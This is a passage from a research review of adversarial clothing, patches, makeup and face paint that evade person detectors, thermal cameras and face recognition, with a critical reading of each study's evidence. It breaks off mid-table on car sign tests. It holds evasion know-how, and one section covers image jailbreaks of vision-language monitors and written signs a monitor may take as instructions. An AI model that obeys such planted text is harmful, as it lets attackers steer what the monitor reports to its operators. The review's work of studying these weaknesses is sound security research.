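Two garments presented in 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, target both visible-light and thermal cameras. A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off instead of the light they reflect, so ink makes little difference to it. Adding one therefore seems a simple defence against clothes that rely only on a printed pattern.

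Long, Jiang and colleagues built a garment that looks like a plain black T-shirt until the wearer switches it on (*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, 2026). Thin heating pads under the cloth warm a dye, which turns from black to transparent at about 30 °C and uncovers a printed pattern. The dye takes up to 50 seconds to change. The pads have computed shapes that show up as warm patches on a thermal camera. The wearer can avoid the attention that loud clothing draws by looking ordinary until near the camera, although a hot day would presumably uncover the pattern too.

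In tests on image files, the visible pattern hid 38% to 54% of the people that four detectors had found in one set of photographs. The heated shapes hid 80% to 89% in a set of infrared images. The physical tests took place in a room, a lift, a shopping mall and a street. Long and colleagues report a success rate above 80% across real surveillance settings, and show the wearer going undetected at distances up to 30 metres and at angles within 35 degrees.

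That would be a large improvement on the other garments, but there is little evidence for it. The main text shows selected frames from the physical tests but doesn't report the number of wearers or frames, or separate success rates for the two cameras. If a monitor raises an alert when either camera detects someone, the wearer has to evade both, so the combined success rate cannot exceed the lower of the two individual rates. A physical rate above 80% for both would therefore mean that the visible pattern worked far better on cloth than on screen, although patterns usually work less well on cloth. The figures need not conflict, because the footage was different and the team made garments only from the ten patches that had done best digitally, but the main text doesn't explain the gap.

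The 30-metre distance is also hard to compare with other studies, because a person's size in the image depends on the camera's zoom as well as the distance. The study compared the shirt with ordinary clothes, so it doesn't show whether the computed shapes matter or whether any large patch of heat would confuse the infrared detector. Testing a shirt with plain warm pads would have answered this.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, give clearer figures for the other garment, which combines printed cloth with areas of metal film that look different to a thermal camera. Earlier patches designed for both visible and thermal cameras worked only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, so the team modelled a clothed person from all sides. They tested the clothing against detectors that merge the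 two images early, midway or late in processing, and against pairs of separate detectors. The average evasion rate was 99.6% in simulation but fell to 71.0% in physical tests. Adding a thermal camera therefore does not guarantee that a system will detect someone who has prepared for it.

### What the newer designs leave open

The studies differ in what they attack, but their physical tests have much in common:

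| Study | Physical test | Digital success | Physical success | Control in the physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, board | Footage without a count | 74% | No rate | None |
| Xu and colleagues, T-shirt | 24 videos, 928 frames | 74% | 57% | Shirts with other computed patterns |
| Wu and colleagues, shirts | One wearer, 360 photographs | Average precision only | About 50% | No control garment |
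| *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* | Three wearers, 192 frames per garment, 2 m | Average precision only | 74% | Garment in random colours |
| Yan and colleagues, patch | 20 trials in each of nine positions, up to 1.5 m | Average precision only | Best when facing the camera | No plain patch |
| Long and colleagues, heated shirt | Video in four kinds of place, up to 30 m | 38–54% visible, 80–89% infrared | Above 80% | Ordinary clothes, no plain heated shirt |

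The first four rows show results against YOLOv2. In the three that report a physical rate, the researchers tested the pattern on the same detector whose internals they had used to compute it. A test with hundreds of frames can still be small if they show only one to three people, because cloth hangs differently on different bodies and consecutive frames look much alike. The wearers also stood, turned or walked as the researchers asked, and did not have to carry a ladder, crouch behind a car or put on a coat in the rain.

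These may be the limits of early prototypes. Repeating textures answer the objection about viewing angle, and the garment in random colours makes that evidence convincing. Clothes such as those of Zhu and colleagues weaken the argument that adding a second sensor solves the problem. The attacks are also not limited to cameras at chest height. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a pattern computed for cameras that look down from above and reports 74.8% success in physical tests, with the detector's average confidence falling from 84% to 39%.

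The reply is weaker on distance. Both textures measured at several distances lost much of their effect within 10 metres, and the one result at 30 metres was reported without the counts needed to assess it. The reply is also weaker on time, because most of the rates above are per frame, and clothing that evades detection in most frames may still fail to hide its wearer for a whole walk. Huang and colleagues designed their pattern to produce long unbroken runs of missed detections for this reason, and they write that earlier patches affect deployed surveillance systems much less than expected.

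## Eyewear, makeup and masks against face recognition

A patterned jacket defeats a person detector only if it suppresses every detection box that could reveal the wearer, but a person can evade face recognition even when the system finds their face, as long as it doesn't match the face to the right name.

### Lowering a score or reaching a face

Most of the studies below compare the lists of numbers for two faces, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

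$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The score is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) measured these scores for ten people using ArcFace, a widely used model. On average, they scored 0.92 against their own photograph and 0.09 against someone else's. An evader can lower the first score without resembling anyone else, whereas an impersonator has to raise the second by resembling a particular person.

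The team then computed two printed forehead stickers for each person, one for evasion and one for impersonation. The evasion stickers lowered the average score from 0.92 to 0.31, while the impersonation stickers raised it only from 0.09 to 0.30. Based on their average scores, nine of the ten people would have evaded recognition at a threshold of 0.4, and two would have passed as their target. At a threshold of 0.6, all ten would have evaded recognition and none would have passed as their target. A higher threshold therefore makes it harder to get through a locked door by impersonating someone, but easier to evade a watch list.

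Doors and watch lists also differ in how many comparisons they make. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, distinguish verification, which compares a face with the stored face of one authorised user, from recognition, which searches a database of known people. If a system wrongly matched two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons (an invented rate), a phone making one comparison would almost never unlock for a stranger, but a camera checking every passer-by against a list of 10,000 people would raise a false alert for about one in ten people who are not on it. The operator would have to raise the match threshold to make the alerts usable, which would make evasion easier.

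### Printed glasses, hats and stickers

Research on wearable attacks against modern face recognition began with glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed patterns for eyeglass frames, printed them on glossy paper and attached them to real frames. Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with a neutral expression. The researchers had full access to the two models they attacked, one of which could recognize ten people and the other 143.

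In five of the six evasion tests, the model misidentified the wearer as someone else in at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, normal-sized frames failed in every photograph, and larger ones succeeded in 80%. The wearer in that test was the only one of the ten people who wore glasses in the model's training pictures, so the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him.

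Impersonation was less reliable. Each wearer tried to get each model to identify them as a randomly chosen person. Two of the six attempts worked in every photograph, two in about 88% of them and two in about 16%. When the team set a stricter confidence threshold, as a careful operator might, the two attempts at 16% failed completely and the two at 88% fell to 75% and 48%.

These models were easier to evade than a watch list would be. They had no match threshold and always returned one of the people they were trained to recognise, so a wearer evaded recognition whenever someone else scored higher. The team also didn't test plain printed frames as a control, and another of its tests suggests that this omission mattered. When the researchers drew randomly coloured glasses on image files and sent them to Face++, a commercial recognition service, several faces evaded recognition immediately.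 Computed glasses also achieved impersonation on Face++ for all four pairs of people tested, after an average of 25 to 134 queries per pair, but the team never printed these glasses.

Later work turned to models that compare similarity scores. In *AdvHat*, Komkov and Petiushko (2019) put a paper sticker with a computed pattern on a hat pulled down to the eyes and tested it on ten people aged 5 to 36. They had access to the internals of the ArcFace model they attacked. As a control, each person wore the same hat without the sticker. In most cases, the sticker lowered the person's similarity score by more than 0.5, and only one person still scored above 0.2. The two smallest drops were for children under ten, whose scores were lower to begin with.

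The hat control accounts for the hat but not for a piece of paper over the forehead. The researchers photographed everyone with a blank white sticker, but only to work out how the paper bends, and they report no scores for it. They also photographed four participants with different head positions and lighting. The attack sticker still worked, though less well as the head tilted back and the sticker took up less of the picture. It also had less effect on other models.

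Zheng and colleagues compared their forehead sticker with the hat method under the same conditions and got a lower average score, 0.31 against 0.38. Their full tests used 5,880 images, compared with 128 in the hat study, but the range of views was narrow. Each person sat still half a metre away while a camera on a rail moved by up to five degrees to either side. Without any sticker, one participant scored 0.83 with a neutral face and 0.66 with a sad one, so an ordinary change of expression can account for part of a low score.

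Zheng and colleagues also write that printed glasses fail against newer models, and cite Komkov and Petiushko as having verified this. Komkov and Petiushko's experiments used only hats, so the claim may be true but needs other evidence.

### Makeup in a corridor

Makeup can follow the shape of the face and doesn't look like equipment. In the corridor test by Guetta and colleagues, the system recognised participants in 1.22% of frames when they wore ordinary-looking makeup computed for each of them, compared with about 48% for bare faces and 34% for random makeup.

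Random makeup accounts for about 14 of the 46 percentage points between bare faces and computed makeup, and the computation accounts for the rest. The random makeup is a strong control because it was slightly more intense than the computed makeup in the digital images that the makeup artist copied.

Each participant walked through only once in each condition, and individual results varied widely. The system recognised one woman in 34.74% of frames when she wore no makeup and in 4.39% when she wore random makeup. A single walk per condition is not enough to tell whether the random makeup happened to work well on her face or she held her head differently that time.

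Few tests come this close to normal use. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 studies with controlled laboratory tests and four that tested complete systems in uncontrolled conditions.

### One painted pattern for every face

Guetta's makeup has to be designed for each person. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a simple pattern that anyone could paint on their face. They considered only stripes and chevrons, defined by their colours, width and angle. A program laid a draft pattern over many photographs of faces and adjusted it to lower the similarity between pictures of the same person.

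They tested the patterns on ten models. Seven were convolutional networks, which combine small neighbouring areas of an image step by step into larger ones. Three were transformers, which divide the image into tiles and learn how much weight to give each tile when interpreting the others. They also computed patterns on four of the ten models and tried each pattern on all four. The table shows how often each model still recognised the person when the pattern was a chevron in unrestricted colours.

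| Pattern computed on | Tested on IResNet50 (synthetic faces) | Tested on FaceNet | Tested on IResNet50 (real faces) | Tested on TransFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 97.2% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Random patterns, average | 89.6% | 84.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| IResNet50 (synthetic faces) | 50.7% | 9.0% | 82.8% | 85.3% |
| FaceNet | 55.5% | 0.6% | 57.9% | 36.4% |
| IResNet50 (real faces) | 68.3% | 15.2% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
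| TransFace | 42.3% | 2.3% | 53.0% | 46.6% |

TransFace is the only transformer in the table, and "synthetic faces" means that the model was trained on computer-generated pictures. Access to the target model helped only a little. The average recognition rate was 41% for patterns tested on the model they were computed on, and 49% for patterns computed on another model. In three of the four columns, a pattern from another model worked better than the target's own, perhaps because the program sometimes settled on a mediocre pattern. The choice of target mattered more, since every chevron defeated FaceNet. Stripes and patterns limited to a few set colours generally had less effect.

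Flat patterns laid over a photograph don't follow the shape of a face, so the team next used an image generator, GPT-5.2, to paint the patterns onto the faces in 92 photographs. On average, the ten models recognised the person in 26.2% of cases with the best pattern, a chevron, and in 88.0% with a random pattern.

The team then painted the faces of twenty people of varied ethnic backgrounds. Each person posed in five positions and at two distances, without paint, with a random pattern and with each of two computed patterns. Those who normally wore glasses posed both with and without them. The team took 1,120 photographs, all in good, even light. The table compares how the best pattern performed on generated images and on real people.

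| Model | Type | Best pattern, generated images | No paint, real | Random paint, real | Best pattern, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 16.8% | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 11.7% | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 44.2% | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 48.7% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | Transformer | 49.7% | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
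| IResNet50 (real faces) | Convolutional | 31.0% | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet50 (synthetic, IDiff-Face) | Convolutional | 36.5% | 98.6% | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| IResNet50 (synthetic, SFace) | Convolutional | 4.1% | 98.9% | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | Convolutional | 3.5% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | Convolutional | 16.2% | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| Average | | 26.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

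Most of the effect disappeared on real faces. The computed pattern lowered recognition by 62 percentage points more than random paint did on generated images, but by 15 points more on real faces. The second pattern, stripes in a limited set of colours, left recognition at 69.3% on generated images and 82.8% on real faces. The chevron lowered recognition by 43 points more than the stripes did on generated images, but by less than 3 points more on real faces.

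A buyer can't tell from the type of network alone how well a system will resist face paint. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that transformers resist such attacks significantly better than convolutional networks, and on real faces the three transformers averaged 93%, against 75% for the seven convolutional networks. But the two models that held up best were both convolutional, and the convolutional average is low because it includes two old FaceNets and two models trained on synthetic faces. A fairer comparison is between the four models trained on the same collection of real faces. The one transformer among them, TransFace, came third, behind IResNet18 and IResNet100 and ahead of IResNet50.

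The generated images were also a poor guide to individual models. IResNet100 ranked third worst on them but second best in tests on people. The team suggests using such images to compare attacks and models without physical tests, but an operator who did so here would have rejected one of the most resistant models.

The paint lowered similarity scores on real faces, but often not by enough to fall below the match threshold. The test was easy for the models because it used clear photographs of only 20 people and thresholds tuned on the day. The team argues that paint might work better against a search of millions or billions of faces, where different people are harder to tell apart. That is plausible, since such a search needs a stricter threshold, but the study didn't test it. Several participants also reported that their phones, which probably use a strict threshold too, wouldn't unlock while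 they wore the paint.

The same reasoning may explain why Guetta's makeup worked so much better, even though the corridor system used a 100-layer network much like IResNet100. That system missed bare faces in more than half of the frames. Many scores must therefore have been near or below the threshold, so a modest further drop was enough. The makeup was also designed for each face, whereas the chevrons had to work on everyone. Nobody has tested both on the same people, so we can't say how much each difference contributed.

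### A plain mask as the baseline

Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that in most situations covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity. The COVID-19 pandemic prompted NIST to test how masks affect face recognition, and it published results in July 2020 for 89 commercial algorithms developed before the pandemic. The algorithms compared an ordinary portrait with a webcam picture on which a program had drawn a mask. Even the best failed to match between 5% and 50% of the masked faces, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Face Masks Disrupt Facial Recognition Algorithms, NIST Study Finds*.

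NIST found that the rate of false matches between different people fell slightly with masks, so masks did not help impersonators. The algorithms generally made fewer errors with round masks than with other shapes, and more with black masks than with surgical blue ones. A mask's shape and color can therefore affect accuracy even without a pattern computed to fool the algorithm.

In November 2020, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* reported on algorithms submitted after the pandemic began and found evidence that a number of developers had adapted to masks. Error rates on masked faces had fallen by about a quarter on average, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics accuracy identifying mask wearers improves in latest NIST FRVT report*. With that improvement, a system that had missed 20% of masked faces would miss 15%, so a plain mask still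 had a considerable effect.

These figures are six years old and come from one-to-one checks with drawn masks, so they are weak evidence of how often a current watch-list camera misses someone in a real mask. They are still a useful baseline for computed patterns. In the Luxembourg test, the best chevron defeated the five most resistant models in only 3% to 9% of cases, no better than plain masks did in the 2020 results. The comparison is rough because the photographs and models were different, but it gives an evader little reason to prefer the paint. None of the attack studies above tested a plain mask on the same people, which would have shown directly whether computing a pattern was worth the effort.

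### What became of CV Dazzle

The best-known anti-surveillance makeup, *CV Dazzle*, targets the detector, which must find a face before the recognition model can compare it. The artist Adam Harvey created it in 2010 as a master's thesis at New York University. *CV Dazzle* uses bold makeup and hairstyles to disrupt the light and dark areas that the detector expects in a face.

The first designs targeted Viola-Jones, then the standard face detector. It checks each part of a picture in about 20 to 25 successive stages, looking for features such as dark eye areas on either side of a lighter nose. It rejects a region as soon as it fails one stage, so makeup has to defeat only one stage to hide the face. Because so many systems used this detector, one design could work against all of them. In Harvey's tests on still photographs, four of the first five looks blocked all four versions of the detector.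 The other blocked three but failed against the version for faces in profile.

Harvey estimates that security systems switched from Viola-Jones to neural networks between about 2013 and 2016. Since 2016, he has advised against using the first five looks. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie, 2016) showed that Facebook's detector could find a face under Dazzle-style makeup, though not always. By 2020, members of the Dazzle Club, which held walks in London in such makeup, were spending up to 40 minutes before each walk testing it on phones and tablets. One member told Vice (2020) that newer iPhones were much more likely to find a face despite the makeup.

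Harvey objects to the conclusion that CV Dazzle "doesn't work", arguing that it is a technique rather than a fixed pattern. Two newer looks from 2020 target neural networks. The objection is fair, and studies such as Guetta's confirm that makeup can still defeat a modern system. But Harvey also says a look must suit the wearer, the algorithm and the conditions. Someone walking past an unfamiliar camera usually doesn't know which algorithm it uses, and a look copied from a photograph may be years out of date.

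### Unrecognised but not unnoticed

Makeup that defeats a camera can make its wearer more conspicuous to people. Vice reported that security guards followed the Dazzle Club on a walk through the business district of Canary Wharf, and that pedestrians moved away from the group. Wilber and colleagues point out that people find distinctive faces easier to remember and recognise. An intruder wearing such makeup may avoid a match but still be easy for a guard to describe.

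An obvious disguise is riskier where staff are watching. Most people who pass a watch-list camera aren't on the list, so a face without a match is normal and gives a guard no reason to check the screen. In a station with no one around, striped paint may go unnoticed until someone reviews the recording. At a staffed gate, a guard would probably notice it before the camera took a picture. Guetta and colleagues note that airports and similar checkpoints often make people take off hats and glasses, and some systems also test whether a face is live and undisguised.

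A system can also pass an unrecognised face to a person. When Wilber's team tested Facebook, the site could prompt the uploader's friends to name a face it had detected but not recognised. A friend who knew the face could still identify it, so the team concentrated on evading detection rather than recognition.

Sharif and colleagues wanted their glasses to look ordinary, so that a wearer could plausibly blame a failed match on chance. They acknowledged that only tests with human observers could show whether this worked, and left those for later. Zheng and colleagues also postponed work on making their sticker inconspicuous, because they considered attack performance "far from satisfactory" even with no limits on how odd the sticker looked. Guetta's makeup seems most likely to go unnoticed, since it uses only everyday colours and techniques. But the team judged how natural it looked by those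 restrictions and a measure of colour intensity, and didn't ask guards or passers-by whether anything seemed strange.

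## From a known model to an unknown one

Most of the clothes and patches described so far worked against a detector whose internals the researchers could inspect. An attacker without that access must rely on cross-model transfer, which means computing the pattern on a surrogate model and hoping it also works on the target. It often does to some degree, but how well it works varies as widely today as it did in the 2013 tests on handwritten digits.

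### Why different models make the same mistakes

Early explanations concerned decision boundaries, which separate the inputs a model puts in one class from those it puts in another. According to *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), Liu and colleagues proposed in 2016 that even differently built models have similar boundaries, so a change that pushes a picture across one model's boundary will often push it across another's. This doesn't explain why the boundaries would be similar. Similar internal weights are an unlikely reason, since *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites work showing that models trained on the large ImageNet photo collection don't have similar weights.

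*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) traces the similarity to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict what a picture shows. A model trained only for accuracy learns to rely on them. Another model trained on similar pictures will rely on many of the same patterns, so an attack that alters them fools both models.

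The evidence comes from training models on deliberately mislabelled photographs. Researchers took small photographs of ten kinds of object, altered each one slightly so that a model mistook it for another kind, and gave it the mistaken label, which looked wrong to a person. New models trained on these pictures identified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the alterations must carry information about real objects. The researchers also trained five types of network on the mislabelled pictures. Attacks transferred most often to the types that learned best from these pictures, as the explanation predicts, though five types is a small sample.

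*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that these patterns are useful only to models trained in the same way. Attacks hardly transferred between models trained with labels and models trained by other methods, such as filling in hidden parts of pictures. Training on similar pictures may therefore not be enough for an attack to transfer from one model to another.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that attacks can exploit how a network stores what it represents. A network usually has to represent more things than it has internal dimensions, so it stores them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. A change aimed at one thing therefore shifts others too.

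Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks that represent seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were statistically independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. The rate rose to 33% when inputs were linked in pairs, and to 98% when they were linked in a ring, which forced almost the same arrangement on every network. When a network had enough dimensions to keep all its classes apart, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Larger image classifiers also developed consistent overlaps from one training run to the next, but the transfer rates come from the tiny networks. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary.

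Under both explanations, the training data matters. *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020) reports that attacks on motion-sensor models transfer well between models trained on the same data but poorly between models trained on different datasets. If cameras behave the same way, a monitor trained on its owner's footage should be harder to attack than one trained on a public dataset.

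An operator can't yet dependably estimate the risk by measuring how closely a model resembles those an attacker could obtain. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested this approach on image classifiers. For some attacks, a simple statistical model predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy, but the results changed with the subset of data.

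### Computing a patch on several models

Attackers often compute a pattern on several surrogates for the same reason that they compute it for many views: a pattern that fools several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. The goal is

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m L_m(p)$$

where *L<sub>m</sub>* measures how well surrogate *m* still detects objects with pattern *p* in view, and *α<sub>m</sub>* is the weight given to that surrogate.

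*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in an attack called AdvAD, which adjusts the weights during the computation so that no single surrogate dominates. Its main patch was computed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and pasted onto objects in standard photographs. The table gives average precision over all object types, with bold figures for detectors not used to compute the patch. The patch computed on YOLOv5 alone uses the 2019 method of Thys and colleagues.

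| Patch computed on | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain white square) | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| YOLOv5 alone | 25.2 | **33.6** | **37.5** |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.6 | 29.3 | **32.1** |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | **33.9** | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | **28.2** | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| All three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The AdvAD patch's effect transferred to SSD, a model it had not been computed on. Compared with a white square, the patch lowered SSD's score by 20 points, two thirds of its 30-point effect on YOLOv5.

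The benefit of a second surrogate is less clear. Against SSD, the AdvAD patch did 5.4 points better than the patch computed on YOLOv5 alone. Against Faster R-CNN, adding SSD to YOLOv5 did not help. The single-surrogate patch was also made with a different method, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the extra model. Access to the target detector did not guarantee a better patch either, since the patch computed on SSD and Faster R-CNN worked better against YOLOv5 than the one computed on YOLOv5 and SSD.

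Zhu and colleagues describe the transferability as strong, but SSD is the only unseen detector in their main comparison, and the other surrogate pairs in the table add only two more unseen cases. All three detectors are convolutional, and the newest dates from 2020. The team also chose its surrogate pair after seeing the test scores, including those on SSD. This probably made little difference, because the winning pair's average was only 0.2 points better than the Faster R-CNN and SSD pair's.

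The printed results are much weaker evidence. The team photographed printed patches on vehicles outdoors and in indoor scenes with people. It reports high success rates but shows example pictures without counts, so the only measured transfer is digital.

### How a test can overstate transfer

Tests show higher success rates when the unseen model is closely related to the surrogate. In digital tests by Huang and colleagues, a patch computed on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 87% of the time, but patches computed on three YOLO versions succeeded against Faster R-CNN only 4% to 30% of the time. The weakest of these patches did no better than a plain white square, which succeeded about 6% of the time. The paper also lists a 79% success rate against Faster R-CNN for a patch computed on YOLOv2, far outside that range, so its figures for this detector should be read with caution.

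Success also depends on which model the patch is computed on and which it is used against. Patches computed on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, succeeded against YOLO models about 74% of the time, while YOLO patches succeeded against Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time. All of these detectors were trained on COCO, a public photo collection, so even the lower rates may overestimate how often patches would succeed against a monitor trained on other footage.

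*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) measures transfer only among YOLO versions, where average precision fell by about 37% relative to reference patterns. Yan and colleagues found that attacks also transferred between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions. This is better evidence because the two detect objects differently.

Choosing the best pattern after the test also inflates the result. Suppose a team tries 20 patterns on 50 pictures each, and every pattern has a true success rate of 30% (invented numbers). The best of them will typically score about 42% by luck alone. Someone walking up to an unfamiliar camera has no such scores to choose from. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did a milder version of this in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, where they chose one setting of their attack by comparing how well the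 resulting patches transferred.

Cao and colleagues' main contribution is to show how misleading the usual score, average precision, can be. It falls when a detector replaces one good box with several partial ones, even though the detector still finds the person. They count an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person in it has no box touching them. The table reports this measure for patches computed on YOLOv2 and pasted into photographs, mostly of street scenes. The last column gives the average for seven other detectors, five of them also YOLO models.

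| Patch | YOLOv2 | Seven unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | 21.9% | 26.1% |
| T-SEA, 2023 | 67.2% | 35.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, 2025 | 71.3% | 45.7% |

On the unseen detectors, the 2019 patch did only 6 points better than noise. The two measures can also give very different results. T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer from a single surrogate model, cut Faster R-CNN's average precision to 53.4, compared with 82.5 for noise, but the share of images with an undetected person rose only from 23.1% to 26.0%. The stricter measure is also lenient in one way, because it counts an attack as a success if the detector misses one person in a crowd. That makes sense for a car that must not hit anyone, but it is less informative about a lone intruder in a yard.

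### Newer detectors

Patches computed on old models have had mixed results against recent ones. Huang and colleagues tried their YOLOv2 patch on the smallest versions of three later YOLO models. YOLOv8 still detected 64% of the people and YOLOv10 detected 67%, but YOLOv12, from 2025, detected 92%. With seven earlier patches, the three models detected between 83% and 98%. A patch computed on one YOLO model therefore may not work well against another released eight years later.

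Cao and colleagues had more success. They computed patches using eight older detectors and tested them on three newer ones. On average, at least one person went undetected in 38% of images with YOLOv8, 47% with YOLO11 and 43% with RT-DETRv2. RT-DETRv2 is a transformer, but it was no safer than the other two. They don't report how often a patch of random noise would hide someone from these three detectors. If the rate is near the 20% measured on the older detectors, roughly half of the successes would have happened with random noise.

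There is some evidence that patches also transfer between detectors in the physical world. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* reports that a patch computed on Faster R-CNN in a real scene lowered that detector's confidence in a potted plant by 42%, and that of the much newer YOLOv11 by 100%. Averaged over detectors, patches computed this way cut confidence by 52%, compared with 39% for purely digital ones. Results for a stop sign varied between detectors, and because both objects were stationary, the tests don't show whether the patches would work on a moving person in loose clothing.

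Transfer weakens when the surrogate model was built for a different task than the target. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) added patches made for classifiers to images given to detectors, and the average precision of Faster R-CNN fell only from 36.9 to 33.6. Adding image noise as well lowered it to 20.9. The noise may have caused most of the total drop, but the comparison has no result for noise alone.

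### Models that describe a scene in words

A monitor can also use a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words, such as "A man is climbing the fence." The patterned clothes and patches described above targeted detectors, so we can't assume the same success rates against such a monitor.

The closest evidence concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a model break its own rules. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites two studies in which jailbreaks hidden in images did not transfer between vision-language models, and finds that jailbreaks written as text transfer well. It explains the difference using two models that give identical answers but store their information differently. One computes *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is the model's internal version of the input *x* and *w* is a set of weights. The other applies the same rotation *Q* to both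 *w* and *φ*(*x*), which leaves every answer unchanged. A change to the input therefore affects both models equally. A change *δ* made directly to the internal version shifts the first model's answer by *w* · *δ* and the second's by *Qw* · *δ*. With many dimensions and an arbitrary rotation, a *δ* chosen to make the first shift large will usually leave the second close to zero.

The paper groups image jailbreaks with internal changes, since a vision-language model converts a picture into internal numbers before its language part uses them. This suggests that a printed pattern computed on one model may not work on another. But evasion may be easier than a jailbreak, because the pattern only has to make the model overlook a person, not steer what it writes. Two products built around the same image-processing component could also share its weaknesses. It remains unclear whether printed patterns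 work across models.

These models read text in images, so a written sign in view can mislead them about the scene's contents or be taken as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to compute a pattern, and because the models all read the same words, there is less reason to expect the attack to depend on the particular model.

### Does keeping the model secret help?

An attacker who doesn't know which model a monitor uses can still guess. A few openly available families, such as YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the DETR transformers, recur throughout this research, and Cao and colleagues describe the detectors they tested as commonly used in practice. This doesn't show how many installed monitors use these families, but it makes them sensible first guesses.

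Results from Cao and colleagues give a rough idea of how much keeping the model secret helps the defender. Their patch did 55 points better than noise on the detector it was computed on and 25 points better on unseen detectors. Not knowing the model therefore removed a little over half of the patch's effect, before any loss from printing. An attacker who correctly guesses the model family may recover much of that loss or very little. A YOLOv5 patch succeeded against YOLOv2 87% of the time, but guessing the family helped very little with YOLOv12.

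Hiding the model's internals helps less if an attacker can still see its scores. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) presents an attack that uses only those scores. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, substantially affected the transformer YOLOS, and carried over to printed patches in a small pilot. A camera on a wall doesn't show its scores to passers-by, but an attacker may be able to buy the same product and test it at home. Secrecy therefore helps more with a system that outsiders can't obtain than with one on general sale. Tests on commercial cameras address this more directly.

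Retraining an open model on the site's own footage might protect it better than hiding which model it is, if the motion-sensor results also hold for cameras. The tests by Huang and colleagues can't show whether this is true, because every detector in them was trained on the same public photographs.

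## From one model's error to a failure of the whole system

An attacker who buys the same product and tests a pattern at home is testing it against the whole product, not only its model. The best evidence on how well patterns work against complete products comes from cars, because researchers can get a car that reads road signs and drive it past an altered sign.

### Three sign-hiding attacks on four cars

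Wang, Xie and colleagues presented the most informative measurement so far in 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference. They tested four commercial car models against three published attacks that hide signs from detectors. Their university, UC Irvine (2025), described it as the first large-scale test of sign recognition in top-selling brands. The researchers used patterns computed on surrogate models. Each trial was a whole drive towards the altered sign, rather than a single frame, and they noted whether the car still recognised the sign. They ran three trials for each combination of attack, sign and car.

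Such a test depends on accurate copies of the attacks, which are often hard to reproduce. For a 2023 simulation study with the same lead author, Wang and colleagues asked the original teams for the code of the stop-sign attacks they had chosen, but none could supply it. They rebuilt two of the attacks and, for the third, printed sign images that its team had shared. One rebuilt attack hid the sign in 61.0% of frames at distances up to 30 feet, close to the 63.5% in the original paper. But the shared image made for Faster R-CNN worked only between 40 and 45 metres, perhaps because the original team had used a differently trained version of that detector. The commercial study also relied on reproduced attacks, so some attacks may have failed there because the copies were imperfect.

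The 30 combinations gave all-or-nothing results:

| Runs in which the attack hid the sign | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| None of three | 28 |
| One or two of three | 0 |
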